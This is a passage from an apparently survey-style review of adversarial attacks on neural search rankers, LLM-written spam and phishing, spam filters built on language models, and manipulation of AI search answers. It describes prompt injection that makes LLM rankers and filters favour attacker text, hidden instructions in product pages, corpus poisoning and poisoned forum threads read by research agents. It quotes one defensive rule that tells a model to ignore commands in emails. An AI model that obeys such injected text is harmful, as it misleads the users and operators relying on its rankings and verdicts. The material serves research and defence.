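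The evidence on whether people notice the changes is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' test, three judges considered 85% of the PRADA documents unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals and 6% of the keyword-stuffed versions. Yet in one of their examples, which rose from 60th place to 35th, "constitutional monarchy" became "constitution monarchy". In Liu and colleagues' later test, five judges considered only 53% of PRADA's documents unaltered, compared with 90% of the originals. That test used a different ranker and only 32 examples per attack, but it suggests the first result was too favourable.

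### Collisions, inserted sentences and mixtures

Unlike PRADA, which tries to preserve a document's meaning, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, looked for text unrelated to the query that the model scores as highly similar to it. They called such a text a semantic collision. Inserting collisions into irrelevant documents moved their median rank from 1,000 to around 10.

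The method requires access to the model's internals. At each position, it starts with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and uses gradients to adjust the weights until the similarity is high. It then searches for real words that come close to the mixtures. The result is usually gibberish, which a search engine can filter by its perplexity, a measure that is high when a language model gives the words a low probability. Ntoulas and colleagues used the same idea in 2006 when they measured how common a page's word sequences were.

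Song and colleagues therefore designed two variants to evade such filters. One fills part of the collision with very common words, as in "of of of", because language models assign high probabilities to this kind of repetition. It fools the filter, but it would hardly fool a reader. The other writes the collision c one word at a time with a language model, choosing words that give a high value of

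(1 − β) × S(q, c) + β × log P(c),

where S is the similarity to the query, P is the language model's probability for the text, and β sets how much fluency counts. These collisions read more like ordinary sentences, though they still have little to do with the document around them.

Later attacks insert text into a document without access to the target model's internals. One uses a surrogate model to find a short trigger text to put at the start of the document. Another uses a language model to write a sentence that links the document to the query. Liu and colleagues compared these with their own attack, which can change words, phrases and whole sentences in the same document.

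Their program learns by reinforcement which change to make next. A change that lowers the surrogate's score for the document earns a penalty. Any other change earns

(increase in the surrogate's score) / (number of words changed) + β × naturalness,

where ChatGPT rates the naturalness. Dividing by the number of words makes up for the fact that a new sentence usually raises the score more than a new word does.

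The table shows how well each attack performed with 25 words against a ranker trained to copy ChatGPT's rankings. The first two columns of figures cover documents from the bottom of the 100 candidates, and the last two also include documents from the middle.

| Attack | Average rise in places | Reached the top ten | Judged unaltered by people | Flagged by a spam detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query terms | 63.9 | 19.7% | 6% | 76.3% |
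| Synonyms (PRADA) | 50.2 | 6.7% | 53% | 40.1% |
| Reworded phrases | 45.9 | 5.9% | 62% | 32.5% |
| Trigger text | 54.3 | 14.9% | 58% | 26.4% |
| Linking sentence | 63.2 | 21.8% | 79% | 48.3% |
| Mixture | 85.0 | 34.3% | 87% | 20.2% |

The mixture did best on every measure. Without ChatGPT's ratings in the reward, the share judged unaltered fell from 87% to 58%, so much of its apparent naturalness came from having a language model check each step. The researchers tested the program on the documents it had trained on. This test is relevant to an attacker with particular pages to promote, but it doesn't show how well the program would work on new pages.

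A page that rises for only one exact query gains little traffic. In *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried to promote a document for a whole group of related queries, such as "shoes for running" and "hiking shoe". They built 200 groups of 20 queries and chose documents whose average rank was between 95 and 100. Their best attack, which adds five trigger words, raised the documents by an average of 36.7 places. It raised 48.6% of them for every query in the group and moved 6.5% into the top ten. PRADA, adapted to query groups, raised documents by an average of 16.9 places and moved 0.4% into the top ten.

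They also simulated a search engine that adapts to attacks. At each of four updates, it treated documents that had risen by more than 20 places as irrelevant and retrained the ranker on them. The best attack's average gain dropped to 17.4 places, and the average gain from inserting query terms dropped from 32.6 places to 7.2. On the real web, the same rule would also penalize pages that rose because their authors had improved them.

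### Planting passages in the collection

An attacker can also add a new passage to the collection instead of editing an existing one. When the target is a dense retriever, researchers call this corpus poisoning. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) describes a white-box version by Zhong and colleagues (2023), based on HotFlip, that repeatedly swaps tokens in a passage to bring its embedding closer to the query's. The passages tend to look unnatural, so a perplexity filter catches some of them.

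Tamber and Lin showed that an attacker can manipulate neural ranking models without optimisation. They inserted the query into random passages or strings of random words, and inserted unrelated sentences into relevant passages. The tests covered five dense retrievers, four neural rankers and two language models that rate relevance from 0 to 3. They ranked each planted passage against the whole MS MARCO passage collection for the retrievers and against the top 100 BM25 passages for the rankers.

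| Planted passage | Retrievers: in the top five | Rankers: in the top five | GPT-4o: rated 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage, query added once | 0–18% | 9–37% | 0% |
| Random passage, query added three times | 34–47% | 43–61% | 0% |
| Random words, query added three times | 53–75% | 48–73% | 0% |
| Relevant passage, unrelated sentence at the start | 33–66% | 42–74% | 97.9% |
| Relevant passage, unrelated sentence at the end | 54–84% | 88–97% | 96.1% |

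The third row is the most troubling. A string of random words with the query in front is worthless to any reader, yet every retriever and all but one of the rankers put it in the top five more than half the time. Tamber and Lin suggest that the added query has more influence on the score when the passage has no coherent topic of its own.

The results in the last two rows are less surprising than they look. For the retrievers and rankers, the attacker started from the passage that already scored highest for the query, so a copy that dropped to fifth place still counted as a success. The copy took first place in at most 23% of cases for any retriever and 17% for any ranker. A passage that answers the question still does so with one stray sentence added, so a rating of 2 is defensible. GPT-4o's perfect rating of 3 for 53.2% of the passages in the fourth row is harder to defend.

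A simplified example shows why an extra sentence barely lowers a passage's score in dense retrieval. Suppose a passage's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings. Three relevant sentences point in the same direction as the query, (1, 0), and one unrelated sentence points in the direction (0, 1). The average is (0.75, 0.25), and its cosine with the query is still about 0.95. An unmanipulated passage with a cosine of 0.90 would rank below it.

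An attacker can also generate a new passage instead of copying a successful one. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write relevant passages and put an unrelated sentence at the start of each. When the passages were about 200 words long, one retriever ranked them first 40.6% of the time and one ranker did so 56.1% of the time. GPT-4o, used as a judge, gave all of them a 3, but it was rating text it had written itself.

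Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Inserting hateful sentences instead of random ones lowered GPT-4o's rate of perfect scores from 63.1% to 41.4%, but the retrievers, if anything, ranked the hateful passages slightly higher.

### Rankers built on large language models

GPT-4o's resistance to inserted query terms suggests that a ranker built on a large language model might resist keyword stuffing. But such a model also follows instructions, which attackers can exploit.

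*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes three ways to rank documents with a language model. In pairwise ranking, the model picks the more relevant of two documents. In listwise ranking, it orders the whole list, and in setwise ranking, it picks the best document in a set. All three methods put the documents in the same prompt as the ranking instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker adds text to a document and the model follows that text as an instruction. The paper re-examines a 2025 study in which injected instructions made models ignore the ranking task and favour the attacker's document.

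A BERT ranker scores each document separately, so a document's words affect only its own score. In a listwise prompt, a document's words can also change how the model treats the competing documents.

The 2025 study recorded each model's choice without the injection, then measured how often the injection succeeded, excluding cases where the model gave no valid answer. Excluding these cases can make an attack look more reliable than it is. If 100 injections produced 30 successes, 30 failures and 40 invalid answers, the reported success rate would be 50%, although the attack succeeded in only 30% of attempts.

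Some smaller rankers had already shown a simpler form of this weakness. Tamber and Lin cite work by Parry and colleagues on rankers whose input contains fixed labels such as "Query", "Document" and "Relevant". Inserting words like "relevant" or "true" into a passage could change its score.

*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) notes that simple attacks without optimisation often fail to transfer between subject areas, and develops a method that optimises the inserted tokens in two stages. It also describes StealthRank, which searches for text that changes the ranking but is hard to notice. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025) extends earlier attacks on product recommendations by language models to a broader set of search tasks. The comparison by Liu and colleagues provides little evidence about these attacks, because its ranker, although it had learned ChatGPT's rankings, was a much smaller model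 that only produced scores and had no instructions to override.

### Proving that the top results are safe

Wu and colleagues introduced certified top-K robustness in 2022. It is a proof that no allowed synonym substitutions can move a document from outside the top K into it. The defence works like SAFER, a defence for classifiers, but averages the scores of the randomly reworded copies instead of taking a majority vote.

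The proof relies on the fact that synonyms have similar lists of synonyms themselves. If the attacker replaces a word with another that shares 95% of its list, the random copies of the altered document will mostly be texts that the original could also have produced. With scores between 0 and 1, replacing n such words can raise the average score by at most

o = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The top K documents are safe if the score gap between the documents in places K and K + 1 is larger than the most that any document below place K can gain. If the gap is 0.15, the proof succeeds when the attacker may replace two words, because the maximum gain is 0.0975, but fails at four words, where the maximum is 0.185. Wu and colleagues mainly considered the worst case, in which the attacker may replace every word.

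For the BERT ranker on MS MARCO documents, Wu and colleagues could certify the top result for only 15.5% of queries, the top ten for 3.0% and the top 20 for none. The averaging also made ordinary searches worse, lowering the mean reciprocal rank over the top ten results from 0.443 to 0.364. This measure gives a query 1 point if the first relevant document is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, and so on, and averages the points over all queries.

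They also reported that the defence cut PRADA's success rate on documents from 96.7% to 40.0%, but the second figure covers only the six of 200 queries (3.0%) that they could certify for the top ten. Attacks could still succeed on these queries because the proof only stops documents from entering the top ten, while a move from 60th place to 50th counts as a success for PRADA.

### Training the ranker to keep its order

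Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, gave up the guarantee in exchange for a more practical defence. They trained the ranker to minimise

λ × (error on normal rankings) + (1 − λ) × (difference between the rankings before and after an attack).

The second term compares the ranker's output with its earlier output, so it needs no human relevance labels. Ordinary adversarial training has no explicit objective for preserving the order of the whole list.

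The researchers tested a BERT ranker on 1,000 queries from the MS MARCO passage collection, attacking nine passages for each:

| Defence | Mean reciprocal rank, no attack | Mean reciprocal rank, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| Training on random synonyms | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
| Certified defence | 0.320 | 0.303 | 56.9% (certified queries only) |
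| Adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| Perturbation-invariant training | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |

The new method gave the best results under attack and performed no worse on normal searches. The first row also helps to interpret PRADA's success rates. Attacks on an undefended ranker succeeded 92.1% of the time, but the mean reciprocal rank fell by only about a sixth, because many of the promoted passages still ranked below the relevant one.

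Liu and colleagues trained and tested their defence against synonym substitution alone, so it may not stop inserted sentences or query terms. Building it also took a lot of computation, because the training set included attacks on ten passages for each of 100,000 queries.

### Detecting altered documents

A search engine could filter out suspicious documents instead of changing its ranker. In the PRADA experiments, a detector that looks for overused search terms flagged between 81.0% and 99.4% of keyword-stuffed documents, depending on its threshold, but only 7.1% to 19.2% of the documents PRADA altered. The researchers didn't report how many unaltered documents the detector flagged, so it is hard to say which threshold would be practical for a search engine.

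In the comparison of mixed attacks, Liu and colleagues also measured fluency. Average perplexity was 44.2 for the original documents, 59.7 for keyword-stuffed ones and 113.4 for PRADA's. A fluency filter would therefore catch PRADA's awkward synonyms more easily than keyword stuffing, and a search engine could use one alongside a spam detector. The mixed attack would be hard to catch with either, since its perplexity was 53.5 and the spam detector flagged it least often.

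Tamber and Lin trained a classifier to recognise planted passages. It missed fewer than 3% of them in most tests, but in a collection of COVID-19 research it missed 8.9% of those with a random unrelated sentence. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of normal MS MARCO passages, a rate that would amount to about 106,000 of the collection's 8.8 million. A second classifier, trained on hateful sentences instead of random ones, missed about a quarter of the random sentences in MS MARCO passages and wrongly flagged 12.6% of the passages in a collection of financial questions and answers.

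### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all these results come from fixed research collections in which the ranker scores only text. Google's ranking also draws on links and has drawn on users' behaviour, neither of which an author can change by swapping synonyms. Wu and colleagues left testing an attack on a real search engine to future work.

PRADA also gets feedback much faster than a web author would. It may try dozens of versions of a document and receive the new rank after each. A web author would have to wait for the search engine to collect and index every version, which took more than a year for some of Boucher and colleagues' test pages. Competing authors may also edit their pages in the meantime.

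The altered page must also be retrieved in the first stage of search. PRADA's tests measured each document's new rank among the 100 candidates already retrieved. If the retriever uses BM25 and the attack replaces a query term with a synonym, the page may no longer be among the candidates.

Researchers usually trained surrogates on queries from the same source as the target's, which made imitating the target easier than it would be in practice. When Liu and colleagues trained a surrogate on a different set of questions, its mean reciprocal rank fell by 25.7%, and their mixed attack became weaker but still worked.

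Planted passages don't require a surrogate model or repeated feedback, so they are probably the more practical threat. They would be most effective in a system that accepts documents from many people and ranks them by text alone, such as a company's internal search, because a new passage wouldn't have to compete with established sites on links or reputation.

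## Language models as writers of spam and as spam filters (2022–2026)

Spammers can now use a language model to rewrite a whole message at once, keeping the offer and the link but changing nearly every word around them, rather than search for the right synonym. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made this easy for anyone, and researchers soon began testing language models as spam filters.

### What rewriting takes away from a filter

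Earlier filters benefited from spammers' habits. A campaign often sent the same wording to millions of people, so a provider could block the remaining copies once some recipients had reported it. Misspellings such as "V1agra" became strong evidence of spam, and odd phrasing exposed senders writing in a foreign language. A well-rewritten message avoids repeated wording, misspellings and odd phrasing. "Cheap mortgage" could become "a lower monthly payment on your home", which contains neither word that the filter in the mortgage example had learned to penalise.

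The variants cost very little. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) paid $2.45 to run 1,443 spam emails through OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, or 0.17 cents per email. At that price, a separate version for each of ten million recipients would cost $17,000. If one recipient in ten thousand responds, which Cormack thought could be enough for a profit, that adds $17 to the cost of each response. Writing 1,000 versions and sending each to 10,000 people would reduce the total rewriting cost to $1.70.

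### Evidence from real mail

The best evidence that spammers use language models to write spam comes from Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), which describes a study with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The team analysed unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The emails weren't labelled as human-written or model-written, so the team assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release and used that mail to measure how often their detectors wrongly flagged human writing. They estimated that by April 2025 language models were writing 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages, which typically ask a senior employee to transfer money.

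The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, but were no more urgent in tone. Some were reworded versions of one another. Barracuda suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters and attracted clicks, though they may have wanted to avoid sending identical copies. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that better writing makes spam harder to detect. That is plausible, but the study did not measure how many emails got through filters, and it used only mail that Barracuda had already caught.

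Real phishing emails tend to be less personalised than those researchers generate. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examined 3,937 spear-phishing emails from a reporting service and found that only 8.6% were personalised, compared with 75% to 92% of the emails its models wrote from social media data. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants, personalised emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether a person or a model had written the generic ones.

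### How filters cope with rewritten messages

Josten and Weis tested SpamAssassin, the open-source filter, on old spam from its own public collection. They prepared one set with nearly complete headers and another with only basic fields such as the sender, date and subject. They then took the messages the filter had caught and either swapped spam-like words for milder ones or had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the text:

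| Test | Full headers: missed | Minimal headers: missed |
|---|---|---|
| All spam, original text | 38.3% | 91.0% |
| Caught spam, after word swaps | 0.4% | 0% |
| Caught spam, after rewriting | 9.4% | 73.7% |

Rewriting worked far better than swapping words, but mainly when the filter had little besides the wording to judge. The 73.7% is only 101 of 137 messages. Josten and Weis report a total success rate of 95.8% for the minimal set, but 1,902 of the 2,003 messages counted in that figure had passed the filter before any rewriting. The model refused to rewrite about a fifth of the messages, and its successor, GPT-4o, refused nearly 95%. The spam was almost 20 years old, which Josten and Weis acknowledge may have affected the results.

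Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared ten phishing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, without retraining any of them. They scored each with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Nine of the ten scored lower on generated phishing than on phishing written by people. The best, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31. Part of the drop may be because the generated and human-written messages came from different sources.

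A second test avoids this problem by starting from the same 1,600 phishing messages each time and changing only the method of rewriting:

| Detector | MCC, mostly synonyms | MCC, free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Free rewriting hurt the performance of the three strongest detectors but not SpamAssassin, which did better against it than against synonym substitution. The freely rewritten messages that got past SecureNet and PhishingV3 contained far fewer explicit requests to log in or submit information than the ones those detectors caught, although both groups of messages had the same purpose.

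Detection rates also depended on which language model wrote the phishing. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek, while a detector based on decision trees caught 87.8%. Both had an MCC of about 0.20, so the second detector probably caught more because it also flagged a lot of legitimate mail. Chen and colleagues conclude that a detector's good results on one model's phishing are a poor guide to how it will do on another's.

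These tests cover only text, and large mail providers do not use most of the detectors tested. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites research in which rephrasing also substantially reduced the accuracy of Gmail's filter and Proofpoint's commercial filter.

### Conventional, altered and generated phishing compared

In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (October 2025), Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues tested the same classifiers on all three kinds of phishing. They trained the classifiers on 24,000 phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and 96,000 legitimate emails from Enron. Their proposed defence corrects spelling and splits run-together words before a message reaches the classifier.

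The table shows the results for a small neural network that averages the embeddings of a message's words. F1 combines precision and recall in one figure. An attack called DeepWordBug produced the altered emails by inserting, deleting or swapping characters until the classifier accepted them.

| Test | Ordinary cleaning | With spelling correction and word splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Mail from the training period (F1) | 99.2% | 99.5% |
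| Later mail (F1) | 86.6% | 84.4% |
| Altered emails caught after cleaning | 18.2% | 88.8% |
| Generated emails caught | 97.7% | 100% |

Spelling correction was very effective against altered characters. But the attack had targeted the classifier without the corrector, so an attacker who could test messages against both together might find changes that survive correction.

It makes less sense as a defence against generated phishing, which has few misspellings to correct. Four of the five classifiers that used these embeddings caught fewer generated emails with the extra steps, and one caught 46.6% instead of 93.2%. The test was also small, using 88 emails that the researchers found convincing out of about 300 produced by ChatGPT and Llama, Meta's open model.

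The network had more trouble with later mail, on which its F1 fell by 13 to 15 percentage points, than with generated emails, nearly all of which it caught. But all the legitimate mail came from Enron between 1997 and 2002, so a classifier could do well by learning what that company's business correspondence looked like. Kulal and colleagues cite a worse result from a 2023 study, in which a spam detector's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT.

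### Using a language model as the filter

The simplest way to use a language model as a spam filter is to give it a message and ask whether the message is spam. The operator can add a few labelled examples to the request, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled mail.

Fine-tuning every weight in a large model is expensive. A common shortcut, LoRA, leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction made from two narrow matrices:

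new weights = W + B × A.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain 65,536 weights in total, and only these need training.

Salman and Basta (2025), in *SpaLLM-Guard*, compared these approaches on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate text messages:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Legitimate messages blocked | Spam missed |
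|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B), instructions only | 72.1% | 52.6% | 1.6% |
| Mixtral, instructions only | 87.4% | 16.8% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4, instructions only | 92.8% | 0.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 97.2% | about 0.7% | 5.0% |
| Mixtral, fine-tuned | 98.6% | under 2% | under 2% |

With instructions alone, the models differed widely in what they classified as spam. Llama blocked more than half the legitimate messages, while GPT-4 blocked almost none but missed one spam message in seven. Examples helped GPT-4 a lot but did not help every model. Fine-tuning gave the best accuracy, but a false positive rate near 2% would still be high for personal mail.

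These are old models, and newer ones do better at related tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly with no false positives. The sample is too small to show that false positives are rare enough for a mail provider. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, a filter that blocks 0.8% of legitimate mail would have had about a 5% chance of blocking none of them.

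Language models may also stay accurate longer than smaller classifiers. When Salman and Basta trained filters on old text messages and tested them on recent spam, the smaller models' performance fell drastically, while the fine-tuned Mixtral's fell much less. But language models still need suitable training data. Tang and Li found that BERT and GPT-2 filters trained on text messages missed considerably more spam when tested on email.

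Smaller classifiers are cheaper to run. Those in Kulal and colleagues' study classified more than 26,000 emails in less than 20 seconds on a desktop computer. A language model would cost $17,000 for every ten million messages at Josten and Weis's price for rewriting. A one-word classification should cost less than a rewritten email, but the model still has to read the whole message. A provider could copy the two-stage design of search engines by sending only the doubtful messages to the large model.

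Another option is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) takes this approach and also reviews earlier detectors. One of them, by Nahmias and colleagues (2024), uses language models to look for signs of manipulation in a message and a simple classifier to decide whether it is phishing. It achieved an F1 of 91% on 333 generated spear-phishing emails, although its training data contained only conventional phishing and legitimate mail. Such results need testing on other people's data. Another detector is built on the T5 language model, and its developers reported a 98.96% success rate on generated phishing. What appears to be the same detector had an MCC of −0.04 on generated phishing in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, which is about as good as guessing.

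### Rewriting with the filter's reasons in hand

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked filters that consisted of a language model and a simple request. Their program asks a model why a message looks like spam, has it plan changes that address those reasons, and rewrites the message. It then checks the filter's new verdict and whether the meaning has survived, and tries again up to eight times. The table shows how often this fooled the filter on spam text messages that it had originally caught, compared with two earlier methods:

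| Attack | GPT-4o | Llama 3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided typos, synonyms and paraphrases | 1.0% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | 0% | 38.1% |
| Guided rewriting | 51.5% | 63.5% |

Unguided changes almost always failed, so these filters did not rely only on particular words. Guided rewriting with GPT-4o cost about 7 cents per message, roughly 40 times what Josten and Weis paid, but a spammer can send one successful version to many people. The attacker also needs to see how the filter classifies messages, as in Lowd and Meek's active attacks.

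A language model checked whether each message had kept its meaning, and it sometimes accepted messages that had not. Sultana and colleagues inspected the results of a cheaper version of the attack on Llama and found that many of the successful messages were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. Some of the apparent successes may therefore have been useless to a spammer.

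### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a document that a language model follows as an instruction. It threatens prompted filters as well as rankers. The operator's request and the suspicious message reach the model as one sequence of words, and nothing in it reliably marks which words come from the operator. If the message contains an instruction about how to classify it, the model may follow it instead of judging the message.

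A naive Bayes filter can't make this mistake, because the words in a message can lower its spam score but can't change the filter's task. The same should be true of a language model fine-tuned to output only a spam score, though it may still misclassify the message.

Sultana and colleagues attribute the difference between their two filters to training. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to prioritize the operator's instructions over text from users, while Llama 3 treated both as a single stream. On a second spam collection, injection fooled Llama 67.3% of the time and GPT-4o 0.7%. Operators can also warn the model about commands in the emails, as Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*. They had GPT-5.1 label 2.9 million phishing emails by theme and requested action, and told it to treat each email only as material to classify and to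 ignore any commands in it.

An attack can do more harm if the model can act as well as classify. An assistant that reads a user's mail and can also send messages or make payments might carry out instructions in a stranger's email.

### Training on paraphrases

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a small classifier to remove such instructions before an assistant reads them. Whether a sentence is suspicious depends on what the user asked for. An instruction to make a payment is normal if the user wants to pay a bill, but not if the user wants a summary of an email. For each sentence sⱼ in a text s, the classifier therefore combines two lists of numbers:

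φ(sⱼ) and φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without sⱼ),

where q is the user's request and φ turns text into an embedding. The difference shows how much the sentence changes the meaning of the request and text together.

An attacker can still reword the instruction, so the researchers had a language model paraphrase the malicious sentences in the training data. Training then minimises

α × (error on paraphrased attacks) + (1 − α) × (error on the original examples).

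Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, and raising it puts more weight on the paraphrases. A higher α often made the assistant considerably safer but moderately less useful, because a stricter classifier also removes harmless sentences that the assistant needs. The right balance differed between applications such as banking and travel. Training on paraphrases usually worked slightly better than shifting the embeddings directly, probably because a shifted embedding may not correspond to any real sentence.

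Training took little computation because Liu and colleagues did not optimise the paraphrases against the classifier. Li and Vorobeychik's earlier method for spam filters, by contrast, computed new evasive messages against each version of the filter.

The same approach should help filters for spam and phishing. Kulal and colleagues cite a study in which training on altered emails raised a BERT phishing classifier's F1 score from 86.2% to 91.7%. But Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a filter trained on one model's paraphrases may do poorly against another's, so the training data should cover several models and rewriting methods.

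### Signals outside the text

Rewriting the body of an email does not change who sent it, so a receiving server can still check the sending server against the domain's SPF list. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver checks against a key published by the domain. Both make it harder to impersonate a bank's domain, but a spammer can register a new domain and set them up correctly. Mail providers therefore also consider the reputation and behavior of the domain and server. A new domain that suddenly sends a million messages is suspicious even if the messages are well written.

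Filters can also check where links lead, which is useful because a rewritten message usually still needs a link. Park and colleagues found that 73.0% of the phishing emails they studied, which dated from June 2025 to June 2026, asked the recipient to visit one. Link checks help less against fake invoices, which increasingly ask the victim to telephone. In an older collection that the researchers used for comparison, phone calls and other offline contact rose from 6.7% of the requests in invoice phishing in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Some senders also put the whole message in a PDF and attach it to a short email, so a filter that reads only the body has little text to classify.

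In Josten and Weis's experiment, SpamAssassin caught 61.7% of the original spam when the headers were nearly complete but only 9.0% when they were minimal, so about 85% of its detections depended on the missing header information. Live filters could depend even more on signals outside the message body, because this test used old mail on a local server, which gave SpamAssassin little information about a sender's current behaviour.

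Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a large provider's filter. Microsoft's figures for the "funding" campaign do not separate the effect of sender and link reputation from that of the text classifiers.

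## Manipulating answers written by AI search (2023–2026)

In AI search, a language model reads the pages that a search engine retrieves and writes an answer from them, usually with links to its sources. Readers can use the answer without opening the pages, so a page's author gains most if the answer cites the page or recommends the product on it. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing content to make such citations and recommendations more frequent. It covers honest editing as well as attacks, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

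### From a question to an answer

The usual system works in four steps. A language model turns the user's question into one or more search queries, and a search engine retrieves pages for them. The system then selects a few pages or passages, often with a neural ranker, and a language model writes the answer from that selection. An attacker can interfere at every step:

| Step | What the attacker can do | What the attacker gains |
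|---|---|---|
| Query | Get people to ask about an unusual name or phrase | A search with little competition |
| Retrieval | Raise a page's rank, or write on a page that already ranks well | The text reaches the system |
| Selection | Reword the page to suit the ranker | The text reaches the model that writes the answer |
| Writing | Add persuasive claims, false evidence or instructions | A citation, a mention or a recommendation |

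For an invented product that no other page mentions, the chances multiply:

P(answer names it) = P(retrieved) × P(selected, if retrieved) × P(named, if selected).

If the attacker's page has a 50% chance at each of the three steps, the answer names the product one time in eight. Text that always worked on the model would raise this only to one in four. Many of the experiments below put the attacker's text directly into the search results or the model's input, so they don't measure the chance that a search would return the page.

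### Quotations, coffee machines and hidden orders

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, ran the first large test. For each query they took the top five Google results, had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, and gave all five to GPT-3.5 to write an answer. They measured a page's visibility by how much of the answer cited it, with more weight on earlier sentences:

visibility = Σ (words in s) × e^(−position of s / number of sentences) / (words in the answer), summed over the sentences s that cite the page.

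In a four-sentence answer, the first sentence counts about 2.1 times as much as a last sentence of the same length. Aggarwal and colleagues then scaled the scores so that the pages cited in an answer shared 100%:

| Change to the page | Average visibility |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Citations added | 24.6% |
| Smoother prose | 24.7% |
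| Statistics added | 25.2% |
| Quotations added | 27.2% |

Adding quotations raised visibility by 41%, while keyword stuffing lowered it. A smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, gave similar results. A language model supplied the quotations and statistics, so they may not be the honest improvements they sound like. One published example adds "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to an article about robots and gives no source.

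In 2024 researchers turned to text that is of no use to human readers. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kumar and Lakkaraju optimised a string of text that made a language model recommend a chosen product first. They tested this on descriptions of ten fictitious coffee machines, promoting two of them. Pfrommer and colleagues extended the idea to black-box attacks. Their program generated instructions, inserted them into product pages and searched for the ones that moved a product up. They used about 1,000 products in five categories. *GEO-Bench* (2026) notes that these attacks also worked on production search engines.

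Instructions can also harm rivals. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr hand-wrote instructions that made models downgrade a competitor's page. Puerto and colleagues report that such attacks lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every site has a reason to attack although all would be better off if none did.

### When every seller follows the same advice

Puerto and colleagues doubted that honest rewriting works as well as the first results suggested. They tested nine methods, most of them from Aggarwal and colleagues, on more than 1,900 queries about retail products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. They ranked sources by the order in which an answer cites them, so a page that moves from fourth to second gains two places.

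Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain when GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best method put a summary for the language model at the top of the page. In the retail test, this moved a product up in 26.2% of cases and down in 12.8%, for an average gain of 0.36 places. Putting the unaltered description first in the model's input gained 2.77 places. If a system feeds pages to the model in search order, ordinary SEO would therefore help far more than rewording.

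Puerto and colleagues say their results don't conflict with the earlier ones, because an answer can say more about a page without citing it nearer the top. They add that the earlier scores drop once position counts, but the drop is tiny. For added quotations, the score falls from 27.8% to 27.2%, compared with 19.3% for an unaltered page. The difference in measures is probably still the main reason the results differ, since even the position-weighted score depends mostly on the number of words.

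The gains also shrink as more sellers adopt a method. When all ten sellers rewrite their pages, any seller who moves up pushes another down. Puerto and colleagues found that early adopters gained most and that the average gain approached zero when every seller used the method. Authors compete in the same way in ordinary search rankings, but here the language model decides the order.

More recent methods learn what a particular engine prefers instead of applying general advice. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that its learned rules consistently beat earlier methods on three datasets without making the answers less useful. *C-SEO Bench* came out earlier and didn't test these rules, so its negative result applies to the older, generic methods.

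### Thirteen words on someone else's page

An attacker doesn't need a page that ranks well if anyone can write on one that does. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied this weakness in systems that run many searches for one question and write a long report. The searches differ from run to run, so an attacker can't predict them. But they often lead to the same few discussion threads. The researchers measured this by a page's recurrence:

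recurrence of a page = (questions for which the agent retrieves it) / (all questions on the topic).

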